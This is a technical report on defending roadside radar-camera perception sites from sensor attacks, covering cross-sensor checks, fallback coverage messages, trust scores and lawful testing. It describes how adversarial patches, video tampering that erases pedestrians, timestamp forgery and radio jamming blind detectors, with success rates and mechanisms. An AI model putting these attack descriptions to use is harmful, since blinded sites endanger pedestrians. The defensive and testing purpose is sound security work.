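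It is nevertheless common to assume that errors are independent. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports an error rate of 2.7% per frame and raises it to the 30th power to get a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ that a false alarm lasts 30 frames. If one cause, such as a hot sensor, affects all 30 frames, the chance could be close to 2.7%.

A longer group of images makes the check less sensitive to short gaps. A rule that requires 15 misses in 25 images takes one second and still detects 99.4% of attacks that hide the object in 80% of images. A single gap of up to 14 images doesn't trigger it, so the ordinary gaps that Huang and colleagues measured wouldn't either. One second is within the time available at 50 km/h but exceeds the 0.8 seconds available at 80 km/h, where the site would need a faster camera or a longer view of the pavement.

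### Which sensor to trust

If the radar and camera disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The site should report an object if either sensor has a confirmed track of it, without waiting to find out which sensor is wrong. The woman the radar tracks then stays in the message while the software gathers evidence about the camera. The one-second delay applies only to the decision that the camera is unreliable.

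*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes a simulation of emergency braking in a car with a jammed radar. The car detected the person in front only when the distance was close to zero. When the software also accepted the camera's detections, the car stopped safely.

If the site reports every object that either sensor detects, false objects from either one get through. An attacker who spoofs the radar can make the site report a pedestrian who isn't there, and drivers will brake unnecessarily. A false report is still better than missing a pedestrian, but a radar track with no camera match should carry a lower confidence in the message.

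The separate tests for each sensor help to identify the faulty one.

| Radar | Camera | Other evidence | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the object | Misses it | Image tests normal | Pattern or altered video | Report the object; after the alarm, stop relying on the camera in that zone |
| Tracks the object | Misses it | Edges or landmarks missing | Covered or dazzled lens | Report the object; stop relying on the camera at once |
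| Misses the object | Detects it | Noise floor raised | Jamming | Report the object; shorten the radar's stated range |
| Misses the object | Detects it | Noise normal, person standing | Ordinary weakness of radar | Report the object; no alarm |
| Nothing | Nothing | Both sensors fail their own tests | Both blinded | Report the zone as unobserved |

In the first row, a radar ghost would look the same as a hidden object. Ghosts caused by reflections off a building tend to recur in the same places, so the site's recordings can help rule them out. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the scene from earlier frames and distrusting the sensor that departs further from the prediction, but they have not tested this.

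With extra sensors, a site can identify the one under attack more reliably. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare groups of three sensors. If one sensor is under attack, every group that includes it is inconsistent, and the other groups still agree. With one lidar and three cameras, they identified the attacked sensor correctly in 98% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their method needs at least three clean sensors because each comparison uses three. A radar track and a camera box can be compared as a pair, so a site with one radar and two cameras could find a single faulty sensor by majority wherever all three views overlap.

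### Detection and false-alarm rates in published checks

A few defences check whether sensors are consistent with each other, although Khan and colleagues describe the absence of such defences as a research gap in their survey. The table lists these checks with related ones that use a single sensor.

| Check | What it compares | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, by pixel | Distances from a lidar and from two cameras, or from three cameras | 99.5–100% | Set to 0–5% |
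| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, by object | Lists of objects from two sensors | 60–67% | Not given |
| *That Person Moves Like A Car* | An object's movement and its class | 99% | 5% |
| *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) | Successive images from one camera | Over 99% | Over 5% |
| *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* | Pixels shielded from light with their normal values | 96–99% | 1–4% |

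Only the first two rows compare sensors, and neither includes radar. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added simulated light attacks to vehicle recordings from the KITTI dataset. They calculated the distance of each point from the lidar and again from a pair of cameras, then counted the pixels where the results clearly differed. The check raised an alarm when the share of such pixels exceeded a threshold taken from normal data.

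The attacks were large, with a simulated laser spot 187 to 375 pixels in radius on images only 375 pixels high. A smaller spot would be harder to detect. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because 1,000 sets of normal data cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 2,600 false alarms a day at ten checks a second.

The weak result for comparing object lists matters most here, because a camera-radar check works the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that many attacks left the objects in the scene partly or wholly visible, so the lists still matched. An object check detects an attack only when the attack hides something that the other sensor tracks, so it cannot replace the tests for a covered or dazzled lens, which also work on an empty road.

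The check in *That Person Moves Like A Car* raises an alarm when an object's path doesn't suit its class, such as when an object labeled a pedestrian moves like a car. An object that the detector misses has no class or path, so the check cannot find a hidden pedestrian. It would still be useful against patterns that make a detector mislabel a vehicle. If its 5% false-alarm rate applies to each tracked object, 6,000 cars a day would cause 300 false alarms.

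The closest parallel to a roadside check is one for cameras that watch ships from the shore. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) compares a vessel's apparent class with its movement, and it lists a test on synchronised camera and radar data as the first priority for future work. Such a test would include noisy radar, broken tracks and wrong matches between radar and camera, all of which would also occur at a junction. There seems to be no published detection rate for a camera-radar check at the roadside.

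### Video with the pedestrians removed

An attacker who can alter the video before it gets to the detector doesn't need a printed pattern. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) used recordings from an intersection on a connected-vehicle testbed in South Carolina. Their software replaced each pedestrian with background from an earlier image of the same spot. A site that receives such video would send vehicles a message that the intersection is clear.

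The YOLO detector found 97.59% fewer pedestrians in the altered images at a resolution of 1280 by 720, and 91.21% fewer at 1920 by 1080. The reduction for Faster R-CNN was about 87%, partly because it kept reporting many people who did not exist. These figures come from 191 daytime images taken two seconds apart, so they do not show whether the attack would work smoothly on continuous video. The team processed the recordings offline.

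The earlier camera defences would probably miss this attack because the brightness and landmarks are normal, there is no pattern to find, and every detector receives the same false picture. Three published networks for recognising manipulated images were only about 50 to 55% accurate, little better than chance. Comparing successive images may not be enough either. In the *STOP!* tests, that method detected a crude replacement of the whole image almost perfectly, but for subtler insertions of a red light, it had to raise false alarms on more than 5% to miss fewer than 1%.

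The radar still tracks the pedestrian. With 97% of the camera's detections gone, the six-in-ten rule would raise an alarm almost every time if the radar detects her reliably. Hasan and colleagues recommend consistency checks between sensors but did not test any.

The attacker needs access to the video stream or the roadside computer. Altering only the stream leaves the radar data intact, but an attacker who controls the computer could also delete the woman from the radar's list or switch off the check. The check is therefore worth running on a separate small computer that receives the radar data directly. Cameras that sign each image cryptographically would expose changes made on the way to the roadside computer, but not changes made inside it after it has verified the signature.

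Altering each image also takes 74 to 172 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. If the attacker keeps the original timestamps, the images arrive later than usual. If the attacker replaces the timestamps, the images no longer match the radar, because a car at 50 km/h moves about a metre in 74 milliseconds. The site can measure both effects, although faster hardware would reduce them.

### Shifted timestamps

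The check depends on the clock, so an attacker can target the clock instead of the sensors. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues studied this with vehicle cameras and lidar in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The usual software pairs an image with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest, provided the difference is below a tolerance, which was 0.1 seconds on the team's test network. If an attacker forges the timestamps, an old scan can pass as current because its timestamp is still close to the image's.

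Delaying the lidar by a single frame cut one fusion model's average precision from 84% to 10% for cars and from 88% to 34% for pedestrians, even though the pixels and laser points were all genuine. Shahriar and colleagues argue that earlier consistency checks would miss such an attack because small shifts cause no obvious conflict. They include *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which looks for conflicts between sensors in space and time, among these checks.

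At a roadside site, a time shift of 0.1 seconds changes the measured position of a car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.4 m, which is within the 1.7 m gate. A shift of 0.2 seconds changes it by 2.8 m, and the check then fails for every moving car at once. The attacker causes an outage, but the failure is detected.

The site can measure the shift directly, because the error it causes grows with speed:

displacement = speed × time shift

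The software can tell a time shift between the radar and the camera from a turned camera because only the turned camera displaces waiting cars. A shift of 0.2 seconds displaces a fast car by metres and a pedestrian by 28 cm. If the position error for each match is about 0.6 m, the software can estimate the time shift to within 0.04 seconds from one car at 50 km/h. With 30 cars, which pass in three minutes at 600 cars an hour, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.01 seconds if their errors are independent. The method has not been tested at a junction.

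Irregular shifts are harder to measure because they average out. Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on the normal similarity between camera and lidar data over three consecutive messages. It ranked an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one with a probability of 0.97 to 0.99 for constant delays and 0.88 to 0.92 for random ones.

If an attacker delays both sensors equally, their data still match. In the tracking tests, an equal delay of five frames lowered accuracy by only 1.4%, compared with 60.5% for random delays. But at ten frames a second, five frames are half a second, a third of the site's slack at 50 km/h. To detect a common delay, the site needs an outside reference. At a signalised junction, it could compare the time the signal controller records for each light change with the time the camera films it.

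Protecting the clock also helps. In one experiment, a rogue device joined the test network and took over as its reference clock, because the protocol did not authenticate the source. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps, message counters and several independent time sources.

### A pedestrian who stands still

The check is weakest for a person standing at the kerb. Many radars discard echoes with zero speed to filter out poles, kerbs and parked cars, and a motionless person can disappear with them. Clothing patterned to fool camera detectors also worked best on people standing still. Both sensors can therefore miss the same person just before she steps into the road.

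Longer observation makes a standing person easier for the radar to distinguish. The smallest difference in speed that a radar can resolve is

Δv = λ/2T

where λ is its wavelength, 3.9 mm at 76.5 GHz, and T is the observation time. In 25 milliseconds the radar separates speeds about 8 cm/s apart, so a person swaying at perhaps 1 cm/s looks as still as the kerb. In one second it separates speeds 2 mm/s apart, and the swaying stands out. Processing this costs computing power, and leaves moving in the wind would stand out as well.

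The software can also use the radar's earlier track. People leave the scene at its edges, through doors or into vehicles, so a track that slows down and ends in the middle of the pavement probably belongs to someone who is still there. The site should keep reporting a person there until a sensor tracks someone leaving or a time limit expires. The operator would have to choose the limit from recordings, because a track also ends this way when a person gets into a parked car.

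The reverse check, in which the camera tests the radar, doesn't work well for pedestrians. If the radar normally misses a person in 40% of measurements, it has a 17% chance of missing them in at least six out of ten, which would happen about 36,000 times a day for a person in constant view. Cars reflect strongly enough for the check, so the operator can restrict it to them. The radar's noise floor is a far better indicator of jamming than missed pedestrians.

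### When both sensors lose the same object

If both sensors are blinded, both can report an empty road, so agreement between them is not enough. The site should accept an empty-road reading only if both sensors have recently shown that they work. One measure is the time since a radar track last matched a camera box. With 600 cars an hour arriving at random, the chance that none passes in a given minute is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the site checks once a minute and raises an alarm when the last match is more than a minute old, it would average one false alarm roughly every 15 days. Red lights stop the flow, so the clock should run only while the approach has a green light.

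At night, with 20 cars an hour, most minutes pass without a car, and during those minutes the radar and the camera can't be compared using traffic. The site then depends on fixed targets, such as a corner reflector for the radar and lit landmarks for the camera.

Neither measure protects against an attack on one object while the sensors still agree on the rest of the traffic. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used two small objects to hide a vehicle continuously from lidar, camera and radar in tests on a real vehicle testbed. Their result weakens the assumption that an attacker needs a patch for the camera and a separate jammer for the radar, although a roadside radar would view the vehicle from a different angle.

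An attacker can also make both sensors detect the same false object. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an infrared projection that creates the object in the camera image and false laser points that create it for the lidar. In 400 recorded street scenes, the fusion model accepted the false object 85.5% of the time. Khan inserted the false data directly into the recordings, so the figure does not account for the difficulty of aligning two real attack devices, which would be easier with fixed sensors.

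An object that both sensors miss still blocks whatever is behind it. A van will interrupt the radar echo from a reflector on the far kerb and hide part of the lane markings from the camera, and the software could treat losing both at once as a sign that something is there. This might work for vehicles but hardly for pedestrians, who block too little. Viewing the object from another direction is more promising, because a shape that reflects radar waves away from one mast may reflect them towards another.

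## Using other observers and telling vehicles when the site cannot see

A blinded site can report a clear road just as a working one would, so approaching vehicles also need to know which parts of the road the site can currently see.

### Coverage, confidence and free space

ETSI (2023), the European telecommunications standards body, specifies the collective perception message. Besides listing detected objects, the message can describe each sensor's type, the area it covers, and the site's confidence that the sensor correctly detects objects and empty space there. It can also include perception regions, which correct this description where the sensors currently perform differently.

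An earlier version, which Ansari and colleagues analysed, had a separate container for free space. Under the 2023 specification, the vehicle works out free space itself. It can treat a spot as clear only if all of these hold:

- The message is recent.
- The spot lies in a declared region with enough confidence.
- No reported object occupies the spot or hides it from the sensor.

Otherwise, the spot is unknown. To find hidden spots, the vehicle draws lines from the sensor past the edges of each reported object. From a sensor 5 m up, a van 2.5 m tall whose far side is 20 m away hides the next 20 m of ground. A person 1.7 m tall is completely hidden in the first 6.4 m of that strip. The site can switch this rule off for a region that another sensor covers.

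The calculation works only if the site detects the van. If an adversarial patch hides the van from the detector, the vehicle calculates no shadow, and the strip behind the van appears clear too. A patch on a parked van can therefore hide people behind it who wear no pattern.

The object list is also incomplete by design. Under ETSI's default rules, a site reports a car again only after it has moved 4 m, noticeably changed its speed or direction, or gone a second without being reported. It reports pedestrians about every half second. It leaves out any object whose perception quality is 3 or less on a scale of 0 to 15, which could exclude a pedestrian that the camera detects only intermittently. Roadside stations may use their own rules, so the operator can choose to include every pedestrian track. The message also gives the total number of objects the site knows about, so a vehicle can tell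 when some are missing from the list.

Ansari and colleagues note that the US message has its own specification, SAE standard J3224. A US operator should check whether the version in use lets a site declare its coverage. If it doesn't, the site needs a separate message to warn vehicles of a failed sensor.

### A fallback sequence

ETSI requires a site to send a perception region when its real capability differs in a relevant way from what it has declared. The specification does not set a threshold for "relevant" or give further steps for a failing sensor, so the operator has to define both. The steps below are one possible sequence.

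| Step | When to use it | What the site sends | What a vehicle should assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the confidence | Detection still works but is worse, as in light fog | A region with a lower confidence value | A higher chance of an unreported pedestrian |
| Shrink the coverage | One zone fails its checks, or jamming shortens the radar's range | A region over that zone with the lowest confidence | The zone is unknown |
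| Send a warning | No working sensor covers the crossing | A notice that pedestrian detection has failed | A junction without sensors |
| Stop the service | The site can no longer trust its computer or clock | A final notice, then no more object lists | A junction without sensors |

The confidence value matters because vehicles act on it. In the earlier invented example, a report of no pedestrians from a site that detects 95% of hidden pedestrians left a 0.1% risk that one was present. If fog cuts detection to 70%, the risk is 0.6%, and at 50% it is 1%. A vehicle that still receives the old confidence value underestimates the risk by a factor of six to ten.

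The site can shrink its reported coverage by adding a low-confidence region over the crossing, without rewriting the description of its sensors. This works because when two regions overlap and involve the same sensor, the one added later takes precedence. A message holds at most eight regions by default. ETSI requires a new region only when something has changed since the last one, and a vehicle that misses that single message would keep relying on the old coverage. The site should therefore repeat the region in every message until the fault ends.

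A region has one confidence value for all kinds of object, so it cannot show that a jammed radar still detects cars but no longer detects pedestrians. Until the format improves, the site should report its confidence for pedestrians. Tijink's *Draft 002*, a working text on ETSI's code server that is not part of the standard, adds a "clearance profile". It would let a site declare that a region contains no object above a stated size and give the probability that it has missed one. The draft's number format cannot express a miss rate above 10%, so a site that performs worse would have to withdraw the profile.

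The site should move back up the sequence only after its checks have passed for perhaps a minute. Otherwise, someone with a flashing lamp could switch the declared coverage on and off.

### The demonstration in Helmond

SECREDAS, an EU research project on the security of automated systems, tested a chain of warnings at a real junction on the Automotive Campus in Helmond, the Netherlands (van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues, *SECREDAS*, 2023). A roadside camera covered the whole intersection, and the roadside unit sent the detected objects to vehicles in collective perception messages. In one of five attack scenarios, these messages contained false data about an object.

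The test vehicle compared the messages with its own sensor data, using a model of how a pedestrian or cyclist moves. When it found a contradiction, it sent a warning to the roadside unit, which relayed it to the display of a second vehicle approaching the junction. A driver remained responsible for safety.

The demonstration showed that the chain from detection to warning can work on a street. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not measure how often the check detects an attack, how often it raises a false alarm, or how long a warning takes, and they leave such measurements to future work.

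*Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues, 2021) measured detection rates for the motion check in an earlier simulation. The software compared each sensor's measurement with a Kalman filter's prediction, which assumed steady acceleration and turning. It ignored a position when the mean squared error over 30 samples exceeded 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.42 m.

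The team injected 50 faults into the roadside data: sudden jumps, constant offsets and gradual drifts. The check detected 72% of them, and in 6% of the tests it also flagged a healthy sensor as faulty. Without the vehicle's radar and lidar, it detected 68% but flagged a healthy sensor in 22% of the tests. Every test contained a fault, so the tests did not measure the false-alarm rate in normal traffic.

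The simulation is weak evidence about a blinded site. It left out missing objects, the fault a blinded site causes, on the assumption that the vehicle's tracker would handle them. The pedestrian was also in view of all the vehicle's own sensors, but the site matters most when pedestrians are hidden from those sensors.

Another component in the Helmond project comes closer, because it checks for stations that report no vehicle where the receiving car's sensors detect one. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give no detection rate for it either.

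### Vehicles and neighbouring sites as witnesses

The Helmond tests also included the reverse check, in which the site observed the vehicles. When a hijacked car sent a message that it was stopping at a red light but kept going, the site could compare the message with its camera data. It then sent the signal controller a request to change the lights and warned a pedestrian, whom it had located by a radio tag.

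Connected vehicles regularly broadcast their positions, so a site can test its own radar and cameras by checking that they detect each one. If a tenth of 600 cars an hour are connected, one arrives every minute on average, and the chance that none arrives in five minutes is about 0.7%. The test can reveal a camera that has stopped detecting vehicles, but not a pedestrian whose patterned coat hides them from the camera.

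Vehicles with their own sensors can also report a pedestrian whom the site has missed, but few are available to do so. If 60 of the 600 cars an hour on an approach share their detections, and each has the crossing in view for 5 seconds, there is an 8% chance that at least one has it in view at a given moment. With four such approaches, the chance rises to 28%. Until far more cars share their detections, a second mast is a more dependable backup.

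An observer used to check a roadside sensor also needs to sense the scene in a different way. In the thesis *Breaking Shared Perception*, Bernardi (2025) simulated vehicles that share only camera data and found that one manipulated input can cause failures across the whole system. A car with lidar is therefore a better check on a patched camera than a car with a similar camera.

An object's absence from another station's message is weak evidence that the object isn't there, because ETSI allows stations to save radio capacity by leaving out objects that others have recently reported. Ansari and colleagues point out that this removes the redundancy that cross-checks need. The rules consider only recent messages, so when a site goes blind and stops reporting a pedestrian, nearby vehicles should start reporting the pedestrian again.

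Neighbouring sites rarely cover the same crossing, but they can compare traffic. A car that leaves one junction at 50 km/h reaches the next, 200 m away, in about 14 seconds. If the first site reports ten cars heading for the second and the second detects none, the second site's sensors have probably failed, unless the cars stopped or turned off. Nobody appears to have tested this as a defence against blinding.

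### Defences designed for dishonest senders

Most research on shared perception assumes that a station deliberately sends false data. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes sensor failures as often predictable and solvable by good design, and treats malicious senders as a fundamentally different problem. A blinded site falls between the two, because the sender is honest but someone has caused its sensors to fail on purpose.

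For such a site, a useful defence restores the missing object without discarding the site's correct reports about everything else.

The approach that fits best compares occupied and free space. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle uses its lidar to divide the road into occupied, free and unknown areas and shares the map. CAD raises an alarm when one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied. It also raises an alarm when an occupied area on the road contains no detected object, whatever the reason.

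In mostly simulated tests, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks, with false positives below 3%. It did much worse at finding every missing object, including those lost through ordinary errors. In simulated attacks that removed vehicles, it found 38 to 43% of the missing vehicles. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute this low rate mainly to ordinary misses beyond the maps' 50 m range. When attacks removed pedestrians, it found about 38% of the missing pedestrians, with false positives of about 14%. The paper appears to swap the labels on these two pedestrian rates, since only the order given here matches its comparison with vehicles.

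In the real-vehicle scenarios, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a potential collision or hard braking. That is too late for a driver at 50 km/h, who needs 2.7 seconds, but enough for an automated car that brakes immediately at 6 m/s², which needs about 1.2 seconds. CAD needs at least one honest station with a view of the spot.

A site with lidar could run the second CAD check on its own data, since a printed pattern should not remove the cluster of lidar points that a person produces. Radar is less suitable for mapping free space. Lidar normally receives echoes from the ground, which are positive evidence that an area is empty, but many radars report nothing whether the road is empty or they have missed a pedestrian.

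Other defences keep a trust score for each station. If the score averages over all objects, a site that reports 19 cars correctly and misses one pedestrian still looks 95% reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, address this with SABER, which keeps a separate record for each combination of station and object. It accumulates evidence of repeated misses in a running score:

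S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ℓ)

Here ℓ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a miss and ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₀)) after a match, where p₀ is the normal miss rate and p₁ is the miss rate the test should detect. With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 50%, each miss adds 2.3 to the score and each match subtracts 0.64. If a site misses a patterned pedestrian in 64% of its messages, the score reaches 10 after about eight messages, or 0.8 seconds at ten messages a second. SABER then compares the site's record for that object with other stations' reports.

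SABER counts a missing object against a station only if the station has declared that location visible. A site that promptly reduces its declared coverage when it cannot see therefore protects both vehicles and its reputation. If the site does not detect that it cannot see an area, SABER can lower trust in the whole site because of one missed pedestrian.

SABER outperformed an earlier trust method called MATE on simulated driving data. With shared object lists, it raised by up to 0.43 the probability of ranking an attacker as less trustworthy than an honest station. Random ranking would give a probability of 0.5.

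*From Threat to Trust* (2025) presents both the SOMBRA attack and a defence, LUCIA. SOMBRA removed objects from a victim's view with 99% success. LUCIA works on neural network features instead of object lists, and reduces the influence of features that disagree with the others. Wang, Muller and colleagues report that it had 94.93% success against targeted attacks and cut mass removals by over 90%.

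Later tests of LUCIA gave mixed results. In *GLST* (2026), it reached 85% average precision against a single attacker, compared with 37% without a defence. But in one of Liu and colleagues' tests with false objects, SABER's detection rate was 67 percentage points higher than LUCIA's, so LUCIA detected at most a third of those attacks.

GCP looks for spatial disagreements and for implausible motion over time. It improved average precision (AP) by 5 to 8% over rival defences under most attacks and by up to 35% under one. If an honest site misses a pedestrian from the start, it reports no motion to check, so only the spatial comparison could help.

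| Defence | What it compares | Use for an honest but blinded site |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Free and occupied areas, and detected objects | Good, if another station has a view of the spot |
| SABER | Each station's record for each object | Finds persistent misses, but may distrust the whole site |
| LUCIA | Neural network features | Untested; the European message doesn't carry features |
| GCP | Positions and motion | Comparison in space may help; untested |

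An attacker can also exploit these defences without sending any data. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specially shaped object was invisible to one honest vehicle's lidar but visible to others. The defences then wrongly flagged the honest vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. A fixed site would be an easier target because the attacker knows its viewpoint in advance.

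The proposed remedy lets each station mark disputed areas as uncertain and leaves those areas out of the trust calculation. It cut the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%. ETSI's low-confidence regions could serve a similar purpose if the receiving software also left them out of the calculation.

A vehicle should treat the site's data as unreliable only in the disputed zone. If another station reports a pedestrian there, the vehicle should accept the report provisionally and keep using the site's data for the rest of the junction.

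### When the radio link fails

Neither the fallback messages nor the witnesses help if a jammer blocks the radio. The site's signal and the jammer's both weaken with the square of the distance. If a receiver needs the site's signal to be ten times stronger than the jammer's, a jammer as powerful as the site must be at least √10 (about 3.2) times as far from the car as the site is. For a car 50 m from the mast, any such jammer within about 158 m breaks the link if nothing blocks its signal.

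Vehicles must therefore treat silence from the site as "unknown", but ETSI's rules also allow silence in normal operation. A site may generate no message at a scheduled time, and on an empty road the only regular content may be the sensor description, which is due about once a second. A vehicle would then need two or three seconds to be reasonably sure that the link had failed, which is longer than the 1.5 seconds of slack at 50 km/h. The site should send its coverage ten times a second, even when it has no objects to report.

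The vehicle can then let each clear report expire after one second. If ordinary interference destroys 20% of messages independently, ten in a row would be lost about once in 340 hours of reception, or once in 120,000 ten-second approaches. At 80 km/h, where the slack is 0.8 seconds, the limit would have to be about seven messages, and one approach in a thousand would reach that limit by chance. Real losses come in clusters, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, so the operator should measure them at the site.

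The vehicle also has to check the time in each message. A digital signature proves who created a message, but a recording of an old report that the road was clear still carries a valid signature. ETSI's messages include a reference time, so a vehicle whose clock is right can reject old ones.

A driver who has received warnings at a junction for months may assume that no warning means no pedestrian, even if the vehicle's software does not. The display should show when the site is covering the crossing, and a map of equipped junctions would let the vehicle report that an expected site is silent. Drivers without connected vehicles are unaffected.

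The site can look for jamming by monitoring noise in its radio channel, or by checking with a neighbouring site whether its messages are arriving. The neighbouring site can then warn cars before they enter the jammed area. ETSI also allows the messages to travel over internet connections, so a mobile network could provide a second route for vehicles that support it.

A jammer that covers both routes can't block a visible signal. At Helmond, the roadside unit could ask the controller to turn the traffic lights red or make them flash. Whenever a site can't reach the vehicles, it could use the same connection to switch to a signal plan that gives pedestrians their own phase, with no turning traffic.

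## Testing a protected site before and after it opens

Most of the figures for these defences come from tests on cars, in laboratories or with photographs, so an operator has to measure how the installed equipment behaves. The tests build on one another, starting with performance under normal conditions, then covering each defence, the message that reaches a car, and attacks by someone who knows the site. The operator repeats them after every change.

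### Ordinary performance by weather and time of day

To interpret an alarm level, an operator needs to know how often the site misses people when nobody is attacking it, which requires an independent record of who was there. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three commercial roadside systems at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Two cars and a pedestrian carried satellite receivers accurate to a few centimetres. A system scored a detection only if it placed the road user within 1.5 m of the true position. The method uses only the system's list of objects, so an operator can repeat it without the supplier's source code.

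Performance can change a lot within a day. The false-positive rate for pedestrians in one of the camera systems was 6 to 8% in the early afternoon and about 46 to 48% in the evening. The evening runs began at 6 pm in mid-October, about an hour before sunset in Michigan, so they are weak evidence of how darkness affects performance.

The detector's confidence scores may also shift with the weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained several detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The YOLO detectors' scores stayed closest to how often they were right, while DETR, a transformer detector, was the least robust. The test images were views from cars, but the results are a reason to check a mast-mounted detector's confidence threshold separately in each condition.

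Some weather won't occur before a site opens, so it can't be part of the early tests. If a site opens in June without having been tested in snow, its messages should report low confidence when it snows until someone has measured how well it performs. Roadside recordings of bad weather from other places, such as those in *CoInfra* (2025), can be used to test the software but not the site's own cameras.

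Simulation is a poor substitute for testing a site at night and in bad weather, because simulated studies differ on how much those conditions matter. In *CarlaNCAP* (2025), which simulated roadside sensors in standard car-safety scenarios, night usually changed the results by less than 3 percentage points and rain hardly mattered. In the simulated scenes that Huang and colleagues used, however, their patterned clothing worked best on a clear night and in foggy rain, with a success rate of up to 79%. Simulation is better at exposing gaps in coverage. The *CarlaNCAP* cameras faced the incoming roads and the middle of the junction, so they barely saw the approaching car in the turning scenarios, where most of the roadside installations added little safety.

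### Each defence alone

The operator then attacks one sensor at a time. Some attacks can be tested safely at the junction while the road is closed, but others should be tested indoors or in software.

| Defence | At the site | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Radar noise alarm | Measure the normal noise floor and the reflector's echo | Jam the radar in a shielded chamber; add recorded noise to its data |
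| Camera tampering tests | Put a bag over the lens; turn the camera by one degree | Dazzle and defocus the camera in a laboratory |
| Patch removal, detector and tracker | People in printed patterns walk and stand 5 to 30 m away | Simulate more angles and distances; paste patterns into the site's recordings |
| Radar-camera check | A person in a printed pattern crosses in the radar's view | Delete detections from recordings; shift timestamps |

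The road has to be closed during these tests because a pattern that hides a person from the mast's sensors may also hide them from a passing car's automatic braking, and bright lights could dazzle drivers.

Lian and colleagues explain that outdoor comparisons of patterns are unreliable because the sun, shadows and camera angle change between runs. Their simulator repeats each scene exactly, once with a plain object, once with random noise on it and once with the adversarial pattern. A team at a real site can't repeat conditions exactly, but it can use similar controls by having each volunteer walk the same route in plain clothes, in a harmless bright print and in the adversarial one. Without the harmless print, the team could mistake a defence that reacts to any bright clothing for one that detects adversarial patterns.

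For each trial, the team should record whether the site reported the person and whether it warned that it could not see the crossing. A trial counts as an undetected failure if neither happened in time. A site that misses the person but gives the warning still fails to provide its service, so the team should count those trials separately.

### What the law allows with a jammer

An operator cannot simply test a site by pointing a jammer at its own mast. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2020) states that US federal law prohibits operating, marketing or selling equipment that jams authorised radio communications, including police radar and GPS. Businesses have no exemption, and local police cannot authorise jamming.

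A shielded room offers a legal way to test jamming. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service*, as they stood in August 2026, a device needs no experimental licence if it operates entirely inside an anechoic chamber, which absorbs radio waves, or a Faraday cage, which blocks them. Outside such a room, the tester needs authorisation. A temporary authorisation lasts up to six months, and the tester must normally apply at least ten days ahead. A test that causes harmful interference to an established service must stop immediately. These rules do not give general permission to jam, so the application should describe the interference plainly.

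Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of testing activities*, the licence that certification laboratories hold for compliance testing does not cover immunity testing, which measures how well equipment withstands interference. A laboratory would have to do this testing inside a chamber or hold a different authorisation.

In the UK, Ofcom's *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023) lists a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine for deliberate interference. Ofcom does not license jammers, but it sometimes issues trial licences that allow deliberate "self-interference", including tests of how well other equipment resists it. The test must be remote, shielded or weak enough that interference outside the test area is unlikely, so an open junction in a town would rarely qualify.

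A team that uses ordinary car radars to create interference can still commit an offence under the UK's Wireless Telegraphy Act. The relevant part of the Act, *Regulation of apparatus*, defines the offence by the purpose of interfering, whatever apparatus is used. In April 2026 the government also consulted on banning jammers themselves, according to MLex's *UK considers banning radio jammers, consults on proposals* (2026), so a team should check the current rules before buying test equipment.

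For most operators, the practical option is to have the supplier jam a radar of the same model in a chamber and record its output. The site's computer can then repeatedly replay the recording or add the recorded noise to live data. If the radar outputs only detections, the replay tests the software that receives them but not the radar's own processing.

### From the kerb to a receiver in a car

A defence that works in the cabinet does not help if its warning reaches the driver too late. The team should put a vehicle radio where a car must start to react, about 37 m before the pedestrian's path at 50 km/h on a dry road, and log when each message arrives there.

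The measured delay can be wrong if the site also misplaces objects. Suppose the site reports every car e metres too far east. If a car passes a marked point at steady speed v, the apparent delay is

l − e/v eastbound and l + e/v westbound

where l is the true delay. With an error of 1 m at 10 m/s, the site seems 0.1 seconds too fast in one direction and 0.1 seconds too slow in the other. Zhang, Meng and colleagues drove back and forth and averaged the two, which cancels the error. The lidar system took 48 milliseconds on average and the two camera systems took 145 and 1,715. The slowest delay is longer than the 1.5 seconds of slack calculated earlier. That calculation already allowed 0.3 seconds for computing and sending, so about 0.1 seconds of slack would remain.

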